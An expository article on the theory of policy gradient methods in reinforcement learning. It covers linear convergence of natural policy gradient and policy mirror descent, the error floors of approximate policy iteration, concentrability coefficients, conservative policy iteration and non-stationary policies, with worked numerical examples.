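# Linear convergence of policy gradient methods with function approximation, and the error floor set by approximation error

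## The problem, the methods and what an error floor is

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect reward. They keep a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and adjust its parameters in a direction that raises the expected reward. Natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade (2001) proposed in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, has the best-developed convergence theory of these methods. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, count trust region policy optimization and proximal policy optimization, the usual choices for robots and large language models, among the practical variants of policy gradient methods.

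NPG and closely related methods have been proven to converge linearly, meaning that the gap to the best policy shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration. In large problems, though, the algorithm cannot store a separate value for every situation, so it has to approximate values with a limited set of features or a neural network. The gap is then guaranteed to shrink only down to a residual level, called the error floor, which further iterations do not lower.

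### The decision problem

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state whose distribution P(·|s,a) depends only on s and a. The start state is drawn from a distribution ρ. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is in [0, 1).

The value V^π(s) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and V^π(ρ) is its average over start states drawn from ρ. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so no value exceeds that number. It is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that count towards the value, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Powers of 1/(1−γ) appear in every bound in this subject, and at γ = 0.99 an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) makes a bound 100 times looser.

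The action-value Q^π(s,a) is the same discounted sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is positive when taking a first has a higher value than following π from s. The advantage averages to zero in every state when actions are drawn from π.

One more object matters as much as the values. The visitation distribution

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

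is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s. The factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to one. If every term but t = 0 is dropped, what remains is the inequality d^π(s) ≥ (1−γ)ρ(s). A policy can therefore never neglect a state completely if runs sometimes start there.

### The performance difference lemma

Two policies may differ in thousands of states, and each difference changes which states come next. Comparing their values looks hopeless until one has the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any policies π′ and π,

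V^π′(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A^π(s,a).

To prove this, we sum γ^t [r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)] over a trajectory of π′. All the V^π terms cancel except the first, so the sum is the discounted reward of π′ minus V^π(s_0), and its expectation is the left-hand side. Given s_t and a_t, the bracket has expectation A^π(s_t, a_t), so the expected sum also equals the expected discounted sum of advantages, which is the right-hand side.

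We can check this on a problem with one state, γ = 0.9 and two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. If π always takes the action with reward 0, then V^π = 0 and the other action has advantage 1 under π. A policy that always takes the action with reward 1 has value 10, which is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) times that advantage.

The lemma writes the difference in long-run value between two policies as an average of one-step gains, which are computed from the old policy alone. If the new policy picks actions with non-negative average advantage in every state, its value is at least as high as the old policy's. If π′ is an optimal policy π*, the same formula expresses the whole remaining gap through the current policy's advantages, which an algorithm can estimate. But the average weights states by how often π′ visits them, while the data come from π. Much of the error floor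 comes from this mismatch.

### Log-linear policies and the natural gradient

Give each state-action pair a feature vector φ(s,a) with m entries. A log-linear policy has a parameter vector θ of the same length and action probabilities

π_θ(a|s) = exp(θ·φ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ·φ(s,a′)).

With one indicator feature for each state-action pair, the log-linear policy is the tabular softmax policy, which can come arbitrarily close to any policy. With fewer features it usually cannot, and states with similar features get similar action probabilities. A neural policy replaces θ·φ(s,a) with a network f_θ(s,a), whose gradient with respect to θ serves as the features. Most theory covers the linear case. *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that deep networks remain analytically intractable even though practitioners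 rely on them.

Plain gradient ascent on θ has two problems. First, the value is not a concave function of θ. Jamieson's lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO* gives an example in which the agent must take the right action in two states in a row to reach a reward, so the value is a product of two probabilities. Two parameter settings give 9/16 and 1/16 of the reward, but their midpoint gives 1/4, which is below their average of 5/16. Second, the gradient can be nearly zero where the policy is bad. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. If H is large and the useful action has probability below 1/4 in each state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy's value is about H/8 below that of the best policy.

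NPG corrects the geometry. A small change in θ may alter the action probabilities a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Fisher information matrix

F(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ], with s from d^π and a from π,

measures how strongly each direction acts on the policy. NPG multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse F†, so that the step accounts for changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters.

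Nobody has to form that matrix, because the same direction solves a regression. Let w* minimise the mean squared error

E[(A^π(s,a) − w·∇log π_θ(a|s))²]

under the same distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives F w* = E[A^π ∇log π_θ]. By the policy gradient theorem the right-hand side equals (1−γ)∇V. Hence F†∇V = w*/(1−γ), and once the step size η has absorbed the constant, the NPG update is θ ← θ + ηw*. The name for this is compatible function approximation: the regressors are fixed by the policy class itself. For log-linear policies they are the centred features, φ(s,a) minus its average over the policy's own actions in s.

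In the tabular case, the regression fits every advantage exactly, so the visitation distribution used to weight the states has no effect on the fit. With fewer features than state-action pairs, the weights determine which states the regression fits accurately.

### Q-NPG and the multiplicative update

Q-NPG, which Agarwal and colleagues analyse alongside NPG, fits the action-values with the raw features:

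w ≈ argmin E[(Q^π(s,a) − w·φ(s,a))²], then θ ← θ + ηw.

The fitted function Q̂(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) is the critic. Q-NPG needs fewer samples and less computation than NPG, which fits the advantage using centred features. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies* that estimating an advantage also requires an estimate of V, which doubles the number of samples. Centring the features adds a pass over all the actions at every regression step. The two methods produce the same policies when the features fit without error, but can differ otherwise.

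What does the step do to the policy? Adding ηw to θ adds ηw·φ(s,a) to the exponent, so

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp(ηQ̂(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose two actions have probability 0.5 each, their fitted values are 3 and 1, and η = 0.5. The odds become e^1 to 1, and the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Fitted values of 103 and 101 would have led to the same place, since Z(s) cancels anything common to all actions in a state. Critic error therefore hurts only through the comparison of actions.

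The same update is the solution of an optimisation problem in each state:

π_new(·|s) = argmax_p { η Σ_a p(a)Q̂(s,a) − KL(p ‖ π_old(·|s)) }.

Here p ranges over distributions on actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/π_old(a|s)), which grows as p moves away from the current policy. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint Σp = 1, gives log(p(a)/π_old(a|s)) = ηQ̂(s,a) + constant, which is the multiplicative rule again. This method is policy mirror descent (PMD) with a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues treat log-linear NPG and Q-NPG as PMD with an inexact critic, and their convergence proofs depend on this equivalence. They minimise costs, so their signs are opposite to the ones here.

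A small η keeps the new policy close to the old one. As η grows, the penalty weakens, and in the limit the update puts all probability on the action with the highest fitted value, which is a step of policy iteration. Kakade observed in 2001 that the natural gradient moves the policy toward the greedy action, while an ordinary gradient moves it only toward a better one. Nanda and Chen show the exact connection to policy iteration for tabular policies. After k steps from θ = 0, the parameters are the sum of all past action-value functions weighted by step size, so NPG uses a smoothed average of past action-value functions, while policy iteration uses only the latest estimate.

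### Three rates

Most results in this literature have one of three convergence rates. For tabular NPG with exact values, Agarwal and colleagues proved a rate of 1/k, with at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations needed to come within ε of optimal, or 2,000 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. With features, their rate dropped to 1/√k, plus error terms, because their proof can no longer rely on every step improving the policy. Yuan and colleagues recovered 1/k with features and constant step sizes, and reached a linear rate by increasing the step size by a factor of at least 1/γ per iteration, again plus error terms. The table gives the iterations needed to reduce a gap of 1 to a target when the constants are 1, the linear factor is 0.9 and there is no floor.

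| Target gap | 1/√k | 1/k | 0.9^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 66 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 88 |

Each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of iterations by 100 or by 10 under the slower rates, but adds only 22 iterations under the linear rate. A linear rate appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis.

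Linear convergence can still be slow. With a factor of 0.999, the gap takes about 4,600 iterations to fall to 0.01, while a 1/k rate takes 100. The linear rate overtakes the 1/k rate only at roughly iteration 9,100. In the theorems the factor is 1 − 1/ϑ, which can be very close to 1. Here ϑ bounds the ratio between the comparison policy's visitation shares and the current policy's.

The convergence rate depends more on the step sizes than on which algorithm is used. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) runs NPG on randomly generated tabular problems, using constant steps to show the sublinear rate and increasing steps to show the linear one. With constant steps, the measured error falls roughly as 1/t and stays below the theoretical curve 2H²/t, where H is the horizon.

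### The error floor as a recursion

A linear rate and its floor come out of one inequality. Let a(k) be the gap after k iterations, and suppose that each iteration shrinks it by a factor α < 1 but adds an error of at most b:

a(k+1) ≤ αa(k) + b.

Applying this twice gives a(2) ≤ α²a(0) + αb + b, and applying it k times gives

a(k) ≤ α^k a(0) + b(1 + α + … + α^(k−1)) ≤ α^k a(0) + b/(1−α).

The first term gives the linear convergence. The second is the error floor, the part of a convergence bound that does not depend on the number of iterations, k.

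With α = 0.9, b = 0.01 and a(0) = 1, the floor is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. In the worst case, where the inequality holds with equality at every step, the gap is 0.41 after 10 iterations, 0.19 after 22 and 0.109 after 44. All later iterations together can remove less than 0.01. With b = 0, the gap would be below 0.01 after 44 iterations and still falling.

The floor is ten times the error of a single step, because errors from earlier iterations are still decaying when new ones are added. Halving b halves the floor. Moving α from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same b raises the floor to 1, the size of the initial gap, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. A slower rate therefore requires more iterations and also raises the floor, unless b shrinks along with 1 − α. The floor is only an upper bound on the final gap, so the true gap can be well below b/(1−α).

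Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, arrive at a recursion of just this form for problems where the long-run average counts instead of a discounted sum:

Ψ(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/χ)Ψ(t) + (χA + B)/χ.

Ψ is the gap plus a second term, which is the distance between the current policy and an optimal one divided by the step size and by χ. The number χ bounds the ratio between the long-run state frequencies of an optimal policy and those of the current one. A bounds the critic's error averaged over the states the next policy visits, and B bounds the error averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. Here 1/(1−α) equals χ, which cancels the χ in the denominator, so the floor is χA + B. If χ = 10 and A = B = 0.001, the floor is 0.011.

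The error floor does not depend on the step size η, even though the schedule makes the steps grow geometrically. Larger steps speed up convergence without changing the floor. In stochastic gradient descent, a larger step injects more noise. In PMD, Arda and Eryilmaz explain, the critic's error is already fixed when the update happens, and η only sets how closely the policy follows the critic's estimates.

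### Two sources of critic error

Since b comes from the critic, lowering the floor means knowing what the critic's error consists of. Write L(w) for the mean squared error of w·φ as an estimate of Q^π under the distribution that supplied the regression data, and w* for the weights that minimise it. Then

L(w) = [L(w) − L(w*)] + L(w*).

The bracket is the excess over the best possible fit, and it is bounded by the statistical error ε_stat. The last term, bounded by ε_approx, is the approximation error, which remains even when the regression is solved perfectly. Suppose two equally common states have the same features but true values of 4 and 6. The best single prediction is 5, with a mean squared error of 1. If a finite sample leads to 5.5 instead, the error is 1.25, of which 0.25 is statistical. More data removes the 0.25, but the 1 remains unless the features improve.

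The data for this regression come from simulated runs. Starting from a chosen distribution, the agent follows the policy and after each step stops with probability 1−γ. The pair (s,a) where it stops is a draw from the visitation distribution. The agent then continues from that pair with the same stopping rule and adds up the rewards without discounting. The run continues for at least t further steps with probability γ^t, so this sum has expectation Q^π(s,a). One data point takes 2/(1−γ) steps on average, or 200 when γ = 0.99. With N such points, Agarwal and colleagues obtain an ε_stat of order 1/√N from projected stochastic gradient descent. Yuan and colleagues obtain order 1/N when the features are bounded and their second-moment matrix is invertible.

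### Errors under another distribution

Both quantities are averages over the states the fitting data cover, while the performance difference lemma weights the gap by the states the comparison policy visits. A small problem shows how much the two averages can differ.

There are two states, x and y, and every run starts in x. The action "left" always leads to x, and "right" always leads to y. Left gives a reward of 0.5 in x, right gives a reward of 1 in y, and the other two rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, always going right has a value of 9 from x, and always going left has a value of 5. The features are one indicator for each action, so the critic must give an action the same value in both states.

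Suppose the current policy goes right with probability 0.01, so it spends 0.009 of its discounted time in y. The true value of going right is 3.98 in x and 4.98 in y, and the best single estimate for both states is 3.99. Its mean squared error under the current policy's visitation distribution is only 0.009, because the policy rarely visits y, where the estimate is off by 0.99. The policy that always goes right spends 0.9 of its discounted time in y, so under its visitation distribution d* the same estimate has a mean squared error of 0.88.

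This error makes the critic rank the actions in the wrong order in state y. The critic estimates the value of left at 4.91 and right at 3.99, but the true values are 4.42 and 4.98. Q-NPG therefore makes right less likely, which makes y even rarer. The policy moves towards always going left and ends with a gap of 4, while the fitting error measured on the policy's own data tends to zero.

The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best fit when the states come from d*. A density ratio connects it to the error one can measure. For any error e(s) and any two distributions p and q,

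Σ_s p(s)e(s)² ≤ max_s [p(s)/q(s)] · Σ_s q(s)e(s)²,

because each term on the left is its counterpart on the right times p(s)/q(s). In the example the largest ratio is 0.9/0.009 = 100, so the inequality allows a transferred error of up to 0.89 for right. The actual 0.88 is almost that. Elsewhere the maximum can be very pessimistic, and the concentrability coefficient C and the relative condition number κ are two ways of summarising the same mismatch.

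One response is to collect the regression data differently. Agarwal and colleagues start the fitting runs from a state-action distribution ν that the user chooses. Each pair's probability in the regression data is then at least (1−γ) times its probability under ν, whatever the policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead fits under one fixed distribution that does not depend on the policy.

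In the two-state problem, starting half of the fitting runs in y raises that state's share of the data from 0.009 to 0.059, and the largest ratio falls from 100 to 15. The measured error of the fit for right rises from 0.009 to 0.056. The error under d* falls only from 0.88 to 0.80, since no single number can match both states. Better coverage makes more of the error show up in the measurement, but removing the error would require a feature that distinguishes x from y.

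## Approximate policy iteration and its error floor

Policy iteration is the limit of NPG as the step size grows. It alternates between an evaluation step, which computes the value of the current policy, and a greedy step, which switches every state to the action with the highest value. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis stated its error floor, the oldest in the subject, in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. The proof is short and shows where each power of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) comes from.

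### The exact method

Write T_πV for the value of following π for one step and then receiving V(s′) in the next state s′:

(T_πV)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)].

The value of a policy satisfies V^π = T_πV^π. Raising V in some states cannot lower T_πV anywhere, and adding a constant c to V adds γc to T_πV. We write T_k for T_{π_k} and T_* for T_{π*}, where π* is an optimal policy with value V*.

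Let V_k be the exact value of π_k. The greedy policy π_{k+1} maximises T_πV_k in every state. One of the candidates is π_k itself, so T_{k+1}V_k ≥ V_k. Applying T_{k+1} again and again can then only raise the values, and the limit is V_{k+1}. Hence V_{k+1} ≥ T_{k+1}V_k ≥ T_*V_k, and subtracting from V* = T_*V* gives

V* − V_{k+1} ≤ T_*V* − T_*V_k ≤ γ · max_s [V*(s) − V_k(s)].

Each iteration multiplies the largest gap over all states by at most γ, so convergence is linear with no error floor. The rate does not depend on the mismatch coefficient ϑ.

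The argument bounds only the distance to the optimum. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) gives an example with two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1, in which the agent can stay or change to the other state. If the value estimates for the two states are (x, 0), with x tiny and positive, the greedy policy moves to the state without reward, and with γ = 0.9 its true values are 0 and 1. If the estimates are (0, x), it moves to the rewarding state, and its true values are 9 and 10. The estimates are almost identical, but the true values of the resulting policies differ by 9 in both states. Policy iteration is therefore not a contraction in any norm, and a proof that allows for critic error has to track how much a wrong greedy choice lowers the policy's value.

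### Where the two horizon factors come from

Now suppose the critic returns an estimate V̂_k that differs from V_k by at most ε in every state, and let π_{k+1} be greedy for V̂_k. The derivation below is the simplest case of a proof in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012).

Start with a single greedy choice. Replacing V̂_k by V_k changes T_πV̂_k by at most γε for any policy π. Since π_{k+1} is the best policy under V̂_k, it is nearly the best under V_k:

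T_*V_k ≤ T_{k+1}V_k + 2γε.

The factor of 2 arises because the critic may underestimate the value of the states that follow the right action and overestimate the value of those that follow the wrong one. The factor of γ arises because these errors are in the value of the next state, which is discounted by one step. *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* makes no assumption about the direction of the errors, but in practice they are often overestimates, according to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025). That paper's variant of policy iteration, RPI, has a lower-bound guarantee. When added to the deep reinforcement learning algorithms DQN and DDPG, RPI matched or surpassed all the baselines on classical control tasks.

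But π_{k+1} makes such choices at every step, not once. The last inequality also holds with π_k in place of π*, so in each state the average advantage of π_{k+1} over π_k is at least −2γε. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is at most 1/(1−γ) times as large:

V_{k+1} ≥ V_k − 2γε/(1−γ).

Kakade and Langford cite this possible drop as the main weakness of greedy methods. With an approximate critic, the policy may get worse at any iteration, which cannot happen with an exact critic.

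To turn this into a recursion for the gap, add and subtract two terms:

V* − V_{k+1} = [T_*V* − T_*V_k] + [T_*V_k − T_{k+1}V_k] + [T_{k+1}V_k − T_{k+1}V_{k+1}].

If a(k) is the largest gap in any state, the brackets are at most γa(k), 2γε and γ · 2γε/(1−γ). Together,

a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + 2γε/(1−γ).

This is the recursion a(k+1) ≤ αa(k) + b with α = γ and b = 2γε/(1−γ), and its floor b/(1−α) is

2γε/(1−γ)².

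One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because the new policy's error recurs at every step of a run. The other arises because errors accumulate over iterations, which gives the factor 1/(1−α) in the recursion.

At γ = 0.9, an error made 22 iterations before the end counts about a tenth as much as the same error in the last iteration. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) conclude from a similar result in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that later iterations should use more samples or a better function approximator.

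Approximate policy iteration may cycle forever, so the bound applies to the worst policy that keeps recurring. If the policies converge to some π, then V_{k+1} = V_k in the limit and the last bracket vanishes. This leaves a ≤ γa + 2γε, so the floor drops to 2γε/(1−γ). Scherrer traces this improvement to a remark by Rémi Munos in 2003. Convergence can't be assumed in advance, although approximate value iteration is known to converge for some function classes, such as state aggregation, where all states in a group share one value.

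### Errors in Q

If the critic estimates Q^π instead, as in Q-NPG, and is off by at most ε for every state and action, the greedy choice loses up to 2ε at once, without the discount γ. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the floor becomes

2ε/(1−γ)².

The two forms agree because an error of ε in V becomes an error of γε in the action-values computed from it. Computing those action-values requires a model of the transitions or fresh samples of every action in the state. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) treats the sampling error as a separate greedy-step error, which is zero when the critic fits Q directly. If the greedy-step error is at most ε′, the floor for a critic of V is (2γε + ε′)/(1−γ)².

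If the critic's error ε is at most 0.01, the floor at γ = 0.9 is 0.02/0.01 = 2, out of a maximum value of 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.02/0.0001 = 200, out of a maximum of 100, so the bound holds trivially for every policy. The bound becomes trivial once ε reaches (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 (0.5% of the maximum value) and 0.005 at γ = 0.99 (0.005% of the maximum). Guaranteeing a gap of 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a critic accurate to 0.00005 on values that may be as large as 100.

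### A problem that attains the bound

The bound is tight, at least for errors in the maximum norm. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave an example in which policy iteration attains it, and Scherrer and Lesner showed that the same example works for value iteration.

The states are 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 is an endpoint with reward 0. In any other state i, the agent can move to i − 1 with reward 0, or stay with the negative reward

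r_i = −2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1−γ).

Always moving is optimal and has value 0. (Adding a constant to all the rewards brings them into [0,1] and changes no comparison, provided that ε is small enough for the bound to be informative.)

Suppose the current policy stays in state k and moves everywhere else. Let the critic underestimate the value of state k by ε and overestimate that of state k + 1 by ε. In state k + 1, these errors make moving to k look worse than it is and staying look better. The discounted errors total 2γε, and the rewards satisfy r_{k+1} − γr_k = −2γε, so the two actions tie. If the tie goes to staying, the next policy stays in state k + 1 and moves everywhere else. The mistake advances by one state per iteration and reduces the return more each time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, staying forever reduces the return by 0.18 in state 2 and 1.10 in state 10, and the reduction tends to 2γε/(1−γ)²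 = 1.8 as k grows.

In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2013) extended the result to modified policy iteration, a family of methods between value iteration and policy iteration that evaluate each policy with a limited number of steps. They concluded that a better bound requires a different algorithm.

The example depends on an adversary who chooses where to place the errors at each iteration, and it attains the bound only in the worst state. For any fixed distribution ρ of start states, almost all the probability eventually falls on states before the bad one, so the average gap V*(ρ) − V_k(ρ) tends to zero. Much better bounds on the average gap may therefore be possible, even though the bound is tight in the maximum norm.

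### From maximum errors to average errors

A regression controls the mean squared error under the distribution of its data, not the largest error in any state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, made this objection to the classical bound and derived a version for weighted quadratic norms. The general form uses the norm

‖f‖_{p,ν} = (Σ_s ν(s)|f(s)|^p)^{1/p},

where ν is the distribution of states in the data. For p = 2 this is the root mean squared error, and as p grows it approaches the largest error among the states that ν covers.

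Keeping the inequalities state by state, instead of taking the maximum at each stage, leaves the transition probabilities in the formula, where they determine which errors count. The average gap is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times an average error over the states where certain runs end. These runs start from ρ, follow π* for a random number of steps, and then follow one of the algorithm's recent policies for another random number of steps. The time under π* corresponds to the horizon factor from the iterations, and the time under the algorithm's policy to the factor from repeated mistakes.

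Nobody can sample those states, because π* is unknown. A concentrability coefficient covers the difference. The simplest one is

C = max P(s′|s,a)/ν(s′), over all s, a and s′,

which compares the most likely transition into each state with that state's share of the data. If E is the critic's mean squared error in V under ν, the floor is

2γ√(C·E)/(1−γ)².

C is 1 if every action leads to a fresh draw from ν, and N if ν is uniform over N states and the transitions are deterministic. With γ = 0.9 and E = 0.0001, the floor is 1.8 for C = 1, but 180 for 10,000 states with deterministic transitions. The classical bound also gives 180 if the whole error is in one state. An error of 1 in one of 10,000 states has a mean square of 0.0001, and with deterministic transitions a policy may return to that state at every step.

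Later work replaced this one-step maximum by averages over longer runs. Let c(i) be the largest ratio to ν that any sequence of i policies can produce, starting from ρ:

Pr(s_i = s) ≤ c(i)ν(s), for all states s and all choices of the i policies.

Two standard coefficients are

C₁ = (1−γ) Σ_i γ^i c(i) and C₂ = (1−γ)² Σ_i (i+1)γ^i c(i).

The extra weight i + 1 in C₂ comes from the two random run lengths, since there are i + 1 ways to split i steps between them. Both coefficients still contain a maximum over states. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that the loss depends on the expected square of the density ratio instead of its maximum. Suppose a state has probability 0.001 in the runs that matter and 0.00001 in the data, while all other states have nearly equal probabilities in both. The maximum ratio of 100 multiplies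 the root mean squared error by 10, while the expected squared ratio of 1.1 multiplies it by only 1.05.

### Conservative policy iteration

All these coefficients range over arbitrary sequences of policies, because an error made at one iteration reaches the final policy through every greedy step in between. Conservative policy iteration (CPI), which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, avoids this. Instead of switching to the greedy policy π′, it mixes a small share of it into the current policy:

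π_new = (1−α)π + απ′.

The algorithm starts its runs from a restart distribution ν, which the user chooses, and measures the advantage of π′ over the states that π visits from there. Let A be that average advantage and M the largest average advantage, in absolute value, in any one state. Kakade and Langford proved that the value from ν rises by at least

α/(1−γ) · [A − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1−α))].

The first term would be the gain if the visited states stayed the same. The second is a penalty for the change in visited states. It grows with α², so a small enough step improves the policy whenever A is positive. Since M is at most 1/(1−γ), setting α = (1−γ)²A/4 guarantees a gain of at least (1−γ)A²/8.

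Improvement at every step means that the algorithm must run out of improvements and stop. Its guarantee then depends only on the policy at which it stops. Let δ be the greedy-step error, the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one, and let τ be the tolerance for stopping. At the final policy π, the best advantage max_a A^π(s,a), averaged over the states that π visits from ν, is at most δ + τ. Scherrer and Geist (2013), in *Policy Search*, give a proof in three moves:

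1. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average of max_a A^π(s,a) under d*, the visitation distribution of the optimal policy.
2. This best advantage is never negative, so changing the distribution from d* to ν costs at most a factor C*, the smallest number with d*(s) ≤ C*ν(s) for every s.
3. The visitation distribution of π from ν is at least (1−γ)ν, so changing from ν to the visited states costs another factor 1/(1−γ).

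The result is

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ C*(δ + τ)/(1−γ)².

The proof involves no earlier policies or products of transition matrices, so the only distribution mismatch in CPI's bound is between ν and the states the optimal policy visits.

The drawback is that this can take many iterations. With A = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the step size α is 0.000025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00000125 per iteration. No value exceeds 10, so the improvements can continue for up to 8 million iterations. Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, also allows for error in the estimate of A and obtains a bound of 72γ/((1−γ)²τ²) iterations, or 65 million for τ = 0.01. Ordinary approximate policy iteration comes close to its own floor in about log(1/((1−γ)δ))/(1−γ) iterations, which is 70 for δ = 0.01.

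In practice, people use a fixed step such as α = 0.1 or search for a good step at each iteration. Scherrer's bound for fixed steps has a floor of order C₁δ log(1/δ)/(1−γ)³, with the worse coefficient C₁ and a third factor of 1/(1−γ). He expects sufficiently small steps to recover the coefficient C*, however. *Variance-reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) reduced the number of samples needed to reach an ε-approximate local optimum from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³.

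The three-move proof does not depend on how the algorithm reached its final policy. Scherrer and Geist used this to show that any approximate local optimum has a similar guarantee if the policy class is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The guarantee then includes an error term for how closely policies in the class can match the greedy choice. Log-linear policy classes are generally not convex, because a mixture of two log-linear policies is usually not log-linear. The result therefore makes a C*-type floor plausible for policy gradient methods with features, but does not prove one.

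### Non-stationary policies

The other way to lower the floor is to use a non-stationary policy, which avoids repeating the same error. Policy iteration chooses π_{k+1} by finding the best action now if π_k is followed afterwards, but then runs π_{k+1} at every step instead of the plan it evaluated. A non-stationary policy carries out that plan by using π_{k+1} for the first action, π_k for the second, π_{k−1} for the third, and so on.

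Running π_k, π_{k−1}, … in turn removes the last bracket in the proof of the classical bound. If W_k is the value of doing so, then W_{k+1} = T_{k+1}W_k exactly, and the gap satisfies a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + 2γε. The floor is therefore 2γε/(1−γ), with one horizon factor instead of two. This observation first appeared for value iteration, in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012). According to the note, finding a good non-stationary policy is then no harder than approximating the value of one fixed policy.

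Storing every past policy takes a lot of memory. Scherrer and Lesner therefore loop over the last m policies, so that each mistake recurs only every m steps. The floor becomes

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)),

and m = 1 gives back the classical bound. For errors in Q, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is 200 for m = 1, 21 for m = 10 and 3.2 for m = 100, and it tends to 2. A memory of about one effective horizon is enough for most of the improvement. At γ = 0.99, where the classical bound was empty, the guaranteed gap is now about 3% of the largest possible value.

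Lesner and Scherrer use finite horizons to offer an explanation of why a non-stationary policy helps even though some stationary policy is always optimal. If we cut the problem off after T steps and solve it backwards from the end, with an error of at most ε at each stage, the solution naturally has a different policy for each stage, and each policy acts once. The errors add at most 2ε(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) to the loss in total. Cutting the problem off adds at most γ^T/(1−γ), which is below 1 for γ = 0.99 and T = 459.

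The chain example shows the same effect. If value iteration produces the sequence of bad policies described above, an agent following the latest one stays in state k forever and loses 1.8. If the agent instead loops over the last two or more policies, it stays once, loses at most 0.18, and moves on when the next policy is applied. Lesner and Scherrer make the loss recur by changing the chain so that the bad action sends the agent m − 1 states back up, and the agent returns to the bad state just as the bad policy is applied again. With that change, the bound for period m is tight for every m.

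### Scherrer's comparison

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares methods including approximate policy iteration (API), CPI, PSDP∞, which keeps adding a new policy at the front of a non-stationary one, and NSPI(m), which loops over the last m policies. All the bounds use the greedy-step error δ, averaged under the algorithm's own fitting distribution. If the critic's error in Q is at most ε, then δ ≤ 2ε. The table omits constants and gives rates for small δ.

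| Algorithm | Floor | Iterations | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | C₂δ/(1−γ)², or C₁δ log(1/δ)/(1−γ)² | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| CPI | C*δ/(1−γ)² | 1/((1−γ)²δ²) | one per iteration |
| PSDP∞ | C*δ log(1/δ)/(1−γ)², or C₁*δ/(1−γ) | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) | one per iteration |
| NSPI(m) | C₂(m)δ/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)) | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) | m |

C₁* has the same formula as C₁, but its ratios c(i) involve only the optimal policy. C₂(m) is the version of C₂ for a loop of length m. PSDP∞ has an error floor nearly as low as CPI's and converges as fast as API, but it uses a lot of memory. Scherrer recommends NSPI(m) when memory is limited.

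The coefficients form a hierarchy: C* ≤ C₁* ≤ C₁ ≤ C₂/(1−γ). If one of them is finite, so are all those to its left, but the reverse can fail at each link:

- C₁ can be finite when C₂ is not, if c(i) grows like 1/(i²γ^i). The terms of C₁ then shrink like 1/i² and have a finite sum, while those of C₂ shrink like 1/i and do not.
- C₁* can be finite when C₁ is not, because a policy that nobody would want to use may still reach states that ν does not cover.
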